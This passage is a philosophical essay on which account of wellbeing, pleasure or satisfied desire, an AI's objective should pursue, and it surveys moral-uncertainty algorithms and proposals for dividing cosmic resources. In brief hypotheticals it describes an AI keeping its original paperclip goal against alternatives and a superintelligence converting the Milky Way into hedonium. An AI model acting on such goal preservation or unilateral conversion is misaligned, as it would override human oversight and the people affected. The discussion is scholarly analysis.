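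Some people accept the genie's universe. Their boldest argument is that hedonium would give us what we already want, and that we reject it only because we confuse happiness with things that usually accompany it. A shopper who always buys the heaviest melon to get the most flesh may forget his reason, and pass over a lighter melon that has more flesh and a thinner rind. Similarly, we may prefer varied lives because monotony usually bores us, and human lives because the happiness we know best is human. If someone could stare at a wall in perfect bliss without getting bored, the argument goes, variety would not make their life any better.

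A more formal version has three steps. People prefer one outcome to another because of the outcomes' features. A complete description of everyone's conscious experiences includes every feature that could matter. So the best outcome is the one with the greatest total value of experience.

The second step assumes most of what is in dispute. It implies that the truth of the dying woman's belief about her son can matter to her only through what she feels, which a desire theorist denies. The conclusion doesn't follow either, because we can also see from a list of experiences which ones are alike and what order they come in. Someone could accept that only experience matters and still think that the millionth copy adds less than the first.

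Confusion could explain some of our reluctance, but that claim doesn't fit Rowland's survey well, since about nine in ten people there chose reality over an equally pleasant life in the machine. Perhaps they would change their minds after clearer thought. If so, an AI that aimed at what people would want after clearer thought would arrive at hedonium without anyone needing to make it the objective in advance.

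### Ideal preferences

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a target of this kind. They start from evidence that we don't know our own desires well. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap. Some of the men who missed it praised features of the face they had rejected, and one mentioned the woman's smile although he had chosen a solemn face.

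People also have desires about their desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggest that an AI should aim at the values people would hold if they were better informed, had desires closer to the ones they wish they had, and had formed those desires in ways they approve of. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". It counts only the wishes that people would share under those improved conditions.

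Unlike present preferences, this target leaves room for moral progress, and it may remove contradictions within a person and some disagreements between people. An AI would also gain less by altering our desires, because its target would be what we would want after a process we approve of, rather than whatever we ended up wanting.

But Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that nobody knows which process to use, whose values to start from, how far they would converge, or whether an AI could work out the answer without doing unacceptable harm. They suggest that neuroscience might help, because the brain's deliberate system for valuing options may contain more consistent preferences than its simpler systems based on habit. Even if it does, consistency doesn't make a preference worth satisfying, since a man could deliberate carefully and consistently about how to ruin his brother.

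The process we use to improve people's wishes could also determine whether pleasure or desire takes priority. If people experience the bliss of hedonium, they may come back wanting nothing else. If they spend years in conversation with friends and critics, they may want to keep those friends and that life. Each group would know something the other didn't, and an AI would need some further reason to follow one of them.

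## Can an AI's objective leave the question open?

A developer who can't tell whose wishes an AI should follow might try to build one that doesn't choose between pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, or that delays the choice. Such a system would be harder to build than one with a single target, and people might miss out on some pleasure or satisfied desires while the question stayed open. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong choice would be.

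### The cost of a lasting mistake

A mistake about wellbeing usually does little harm today, because money, education and health care tend to bring people both pleasure and more of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that accounts of wellbeing would stop agreeing in practice once a civilisation could design new kinds of beings. It could fill space with machines that feel bliss but never learn anything or make a friend, or with beings that get all they want and feel very little. It could also devote all its resources to lives full of friendship and discovery, even though they could have produced far more bliss. Each of these futures may be excellent on one account and lose nearly all its value on another.

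The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Future technology will allow people to create beings that do extremely well on one account of wellbeing and badly on another.
2. The first settlement of space will commit almost all the resources that anyone will ever have.
3. On most plausible moral views, a future achieves most of its possible value only if people use those resources in nearly the best way.

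So one lasting mistake about wellbeing could lose most of the future's value.

Premise 3 claims more than it seems to. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles, so a future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and human extinction. In one possible future, a hundred billion people live around the solar system, all of them wonderfully happy, free and at peace. If this future has less than half the value of the best, we should prefer the coin toss to a guarantee of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive but conclude that it is probably right.

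One of their reasons is that a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. In a simple model, they multiply several independent scores between 0 and 1, which could represent things such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five random scores, the average future is worth only about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on wellbeing is worth 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07, compared with 0.74 if we averaged the scores. Multiplying makes sense if autonomy and diversity are worth little to beings whose lives contain nothing good for them. It makes less sense for a pluralist who adds pleasure and satisfied desire together, because a future with only one of them still has the value that one contributes.

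Another reason is scale. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that never leaves the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Putting a ceiling on value may make little difference. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, one happy solar system might get us most of the way to it. But in that case, if happiness and suffering have separate ceilings, one solar system's worth of suffering could cancel more than half the value of a universe full of happiness.

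Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of view on which a great future is easy to reach, and it sets a low ceiling on the balance of happiness over suffering that humanity produces. They think it is implausible, partly because, on that view, adding one happy solar system to a universe evenly split between bliss and misery could turn it from worthless into mostly great. The objection is good, but someone who is sure that the happy solar system is better than the coin toss can reverse the argument and treat this as evidence against the other views.

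Premise 2 is mostly a prediction. People who had turned a galaxy into hedonium might be able to dismantle it, but they probably wouldn't want to if they still held the beliefs that led them to make it. An AI might be even less willing. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why using the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If something prompted it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and would usually keep the one it had.

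The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent AI couldn't just see that the other goal was better. Häggström replied that such an AI's goal would all along have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some more fundamental measure, not just making paperclips. An AI that leaves the question of wellbeing open also needs such a measure. If we tell it to satisfy people's desires until it learns that only pleasure matters, the instruction has no clear meaning unless we also specify what would count as learning this.

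### Machines with several moral theories

Researchers have mostly tried a simpler approach, which is to give a machine several moral theories and a credence in each. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out a framework of this kind that Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017. The machine starts with a list of actions, a credence in each theory, and each theory's scores or ranking of the actions. It then takes four steps:

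1. It merges the theories whose units are comparable, weighting each by its credence.
2. It gives Borda scores to the actions on theories that only rank them.
3. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. It multiplies the results by the credences, adds them up and chooses the action with the highest total.

In the first step, someone has to tell the machine which theories are comparable. A designer who included hedonism and the preference-based account would therefore need to take a position on exchange rates between the two before the machine could start.

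Bogosian didn't provide a working algorithm, but Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, wrote and tested two. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores. Ecoffet and Lehman gave it separate scores for two moral theories and had the theories vote on what to do.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and gets the same budget of votes. At every step, each program votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. A program that uses many votes early has fewer left for later steps.

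Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in small grid worlds with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which is based on rules, counts only those the agent harms by intervening. When the agent had a single choice to make, both programs used their whole voting budget at once, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the next one would threaten, the programs learned to save votes, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

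Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Pushing the man was best on the utilitarian theory and doing nothing was best on the deontological one. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artifacts.

The alternative, *variance voting*, is a version of MacAskill's method that divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary across all the situations the agent meets. Suppose half the trolleys threaten two people and half threaten ten. On the utilitarian theory, flipping the switch is better by 1 or by 9, and on the deontological theory, doing nothing is always better by 1. The typical spreads are about 3.2 and 0.5. After rescaling, flipping is better by 0.31 or 2.81 on the utilitarian theory,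 and doing nothing is always better by 2 on the deontological theory. With equal credences, the agent does nothing when two people are in danger and flips the switch when ten are. So the method can take account of stakes even when there are only two options, which it can't do when applied to one choice in isolation.

In the experiments, an agent using variance voting took account of the stakes and often chose the compromise. But the method had the same problem the trustee met when she added an absurd option. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a way to trigger a "doomsday" that neither theory favoured, it became less likely to flip the switch, because the extra option weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. Nash voting didn't have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman don't say which method is best, because they expect any method to involve such trade-offs.

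Their agents can train with many different sets of credences, so a designer who changes her mind can change an agent's credences without retraining it. This is especially useful for keeping a question open, although the agent doesn't revise its credences itself.

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank theories instead of weighing them. In its example, where someone can steal insulin or wait, a utilitarian theory that the designer ranks higher takes priority however much is at stake according to the other theory. Ranking hedonism above the preference-based account would therefore settle the question instead of leaving it open. If the theories share a rank, the planner needs a further rule.

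### Scores and credences from language models

The grid worlds were simple enough for the designers to write every score by hand. Takeshita and colleagues got their scores from language models, which they trained on crowdworkers' judgements about utilitarianism, duties and virtues. They gave the three theories equal credence because philosophers' support for them is roughly equal. In a survey they cite, 32% favoured consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism), 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

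The combined model matched common-sense moral judgements in 82.3% of test cases, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Takeshita and colleagues also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare it with Delphi, a model trained directly on ordinary people's moral judgements. The combined model gave the right answer in 14 of 16 cases and Delphi in 13. The students mostly thought neither would be much help as an adviser, because neither gave reasons. This was a very small test. Agreement with common sense is also an odd measure of success here, since one reason for using several theories was that common sense might be wrong.

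The utilitarian model also shows how easily training can accidentally settle what wellbeing consists of. Crowdworkers judged the wellbeing of a person in a short description, and the model learned a single score from their judgements. Because that score doesn't separate pleasure from satisfied desire, the two could no longer be given separate credences.

Language models can do other parts of the work:

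- *MoralReason* (2025) trains them to apply one chosen framework consistently in new situations. This could give better scores for each theory, but a designer would still have to combine them.
- *MET* (2026) has a model choose how to handle moral uncertainty. Its options include reasoning within one framework, picking the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the worst harm. The trustee's example showed that such rules can recommend different things, so the model's choice of a rule may also decide what it recommends.
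- *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools moral scores from several models, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and then adjusts models that stray too far from the consensus. This may correct mistakes, but it could also remove a dissenting model that was right.

Without special training, models may express little doubt. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models were indecisive far less often than people when choosing who should get a kidney, even though they could choose to toss a coin.

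Credences could also come from the public. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), by Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus, represents moral uncertainty by dividing people into a few classes with different moral preferences. TU Delft gives the example of an AI that makes decisions about transport policy. This seems fair for public policy. But if 70% of people thought that satisfied desires mattered more than pleasure, it wouldn't follow that they were 70% likely to be right.

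Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a system should also consider its circumstances when it combines moral theories. One reason is that consequentialist theories assume the system can predict the results of its actions. They show that considering circumstances in this way can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that an option that is better on every theory should be better overall.

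Suppose a care robot must choose between two routines, A and B, for its patients, who are split evenly between two wards. The robot gives hedonism a weight of 0.1 in the first ward, where it is bad at reading patients' feelings, and 0.9 in the second, where it is bad at finding out what they want. The preference-based account gets the remaining weight. The table shows how much better routine A is than routine B.

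| | First ward | Second ward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Preference-based account | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted result | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

On average A is better on both theories, but the robot prefers B in both wards. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the combined data reverses when the groups are separated. Another explanation is that the robot shouldn't have changed its credence in hedonism at all, because being bad at reading feelings is a reason to be unsure how much pleasure a routine brings, not evidence that pleasure matters less.

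The systems need quite different inputs, and the researchers have tried them on only a few kinds of moral disagreement.

| Work | What the system needs | Moral views |
|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Credences, and a score for every action in every situation | Utilitarianism and deontology |
| *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* | A ranking of theories, and the worth of each outcome on each theory | A utilitarian theory that favours stealing the insulin and one that favours waiting |
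| Takeshita and colleagues | Credences, and labelled examples for each theory | Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics |
| *MoralReason* | Moral scenarios, with reasoning for each framework | Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics |
| *Computer Says I Don’t Know* | Evidence of people's moral preferences | Classes of people with different preferences |

None of these tests compares hedonism with a preference-based account. The voting algorithms could handle the two theories without much change, but a designer would need one way to measure pleasure and another to measure satisfied desire, including desires that come true without anyone noticing.

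### Dividing the universe

We could give each account a share of the available resources without waiting for an answer. Häggström discusses a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what to do if hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. It would then be best to turn everything, including people, into hedonium. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests converting almost all of the reachable universe but keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. By Bostrom's count, a hundred billion galaxies would still be used for pleasure.

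David Pearce makes a similar proposal in forum posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). Existing kinds of sentient beings would live in one region, perhaps our local supercluster of galaxies, surrounded by hedonium. They could cautiously raise their own capacity for happiness, and nobody would create any more experiences worse than neutral. Pearce thinks classical utilitarians may have to insist on the hedonium, while most preference utilitarians would be indifferent to it, as would negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering.

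How good Bostrom's division is depends heavily on the theory.

| Theory | What it achieves of its best outcome |
|---|---|
| Total hedonism | About 99.999999999% |
| Preference theory that counts only existing people | Nearly everything, if they don't mind what happens in other galaxies |
| Preference theory that also counts new satisfied desires | About 0.000000001% |
| Antifrustrationism | Depends on how many desires people in the preserve have to give up, if hedonium has no frustrated desires |

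A total hedonist would lose only one part in a hundred billion, but she would still prefer to have the last galaxy, which could contain an astronomical amount of pleasure. What might persuade her to accept the division is the risk of failure. Suppose she has a probability *p* of getting everything if she insists on it and *q* of getting hedonium in all the other galaxies if she compromises. She should compromise if

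*q* × (1 − 10⁻¹¹) > *p*.

Even a one-in-a-billion improvement in her chances would be worth giving up the Milky Way. But if she could take everything without risk, her theory would give her no reason to spare the preserve.

Two theories that are both linear in resources are much harder to reconcile. Suppose one counts pleasure and the other counts new satisfied desires. Devoting a share of the galaxies to either good would achieve the same share of that theory's best outcome. Both shares can't be more than half, so no division would produce what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "mostly-great" future on both theories. Minds that combine both goods would again be the exception. If, from the same resources, such minds produced 80% as much pleasure as hedonium and 70% as many satisfied desires as minds designed only to satisfy desires, a universe full of them would be mostly great on both theories.

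Pearce may be too quick to assume that preference utilitarians would be indifferent. On the standard desire theory, a person's wish for the distant stars to stay as they are counts even if that person never learns what happens to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on certain environmentalist views, it might be best to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve. If billions of people wanted this, the sea of hedonium would frustrate very many desires.

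Any such division also assumes that people can decide what an AI will pursue. Häggström considers the possibility that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. If all three claims were true and hedonistic utilitarianism were the correct theory, a superintelligent AI might turn the Milky Way into hedonium too. Häggström is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out.

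### Waiting before irreversible steps

Nobody has to decide yet how to divide the universe, and people might come to regret the division they choose. OpenAI was able to start withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a civilisation that had committed its galaxies to the wrong kind of mind might be unable to reverse the decision. So it seems sensible to keep options open and reflect first.

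How long to wait depends on how many resources we would lose by waiting and how much we expect to learn. Suppose a civilisation has a 60% chance of choosing the right account of wellbeing now and an 80% chance after a thousand years of reflection. If the wrong choice has no value, waiting is better as long as it loses less than a quarter of the resources. If the wrong choice has half the value of the right one, waiting is better only if it loses less than a ninth. The case for delay is therefore strongest for people who accept premise 3 of the argument about lasting mistakes.

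An AI would still have to act while the question is open. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes, because very plausible moral judgements can form a cycle. For example, one principle might imply that world B is at least as good as world A, another that C is at least as good as B, and a third that A is better than C. A system with a complete ranking has to violate at least one of these principles. Eckersley proposes treating some of the comparisons as uncertain instead, and he proves that at least two must be. If B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C must be at least as good as A, so the comparison between A and C can't be the only uncertain one.

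When a system can't rank its options, Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look harder for one that is clearly better, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal. In the valley case, looking harder seems the most promising, because the system might find an uninhabited site for the computing centre. If it can't find one, doing nothing has the same result as deciding in the villagers' favour, because the villagers stay where they are and the digital minds aren't created.

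The main objection to delay is that it gives some people much of what they want for as long as it lasts, and if the reflection never ends, they get their way permanently. On the prior-existence view, a long and comfortable delay may do very little harm, but for a total hedonist, every year without hedonium is an enormous loss. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering may also object to delay, since billions of farmed animals may suffer while people deliberate. An AI uncertain between these views could ask for human supervision, but its supervisors would be people who exist now, many of whom have a strong interest in not being replaced.

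Reflection can also go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so without reflecting on them, or that values might drift until they were worth nothing. A society could also become so afraid of moral error that it turned overbearing and stifled the openness it needed to learn. And future people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were content with mediocre circumstances, in which case asking them whether anything was wrong would reveal very little.

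One way to share the losses from waiting would be to run small trials of each kind of future. A few computers could produce intense pleasure, for example, while most resources stayed uncommitted. But even a small trial may be hard to reverse, because turning off the computers would end the existence of happy minds. A hedonist would count this as losing all the pleasure they would have gone on to feel. A desire theorist who gave weight only to existing beings might have had no reason to create these minds, but she would have a reason to keep them running if they had come to want to go on living.
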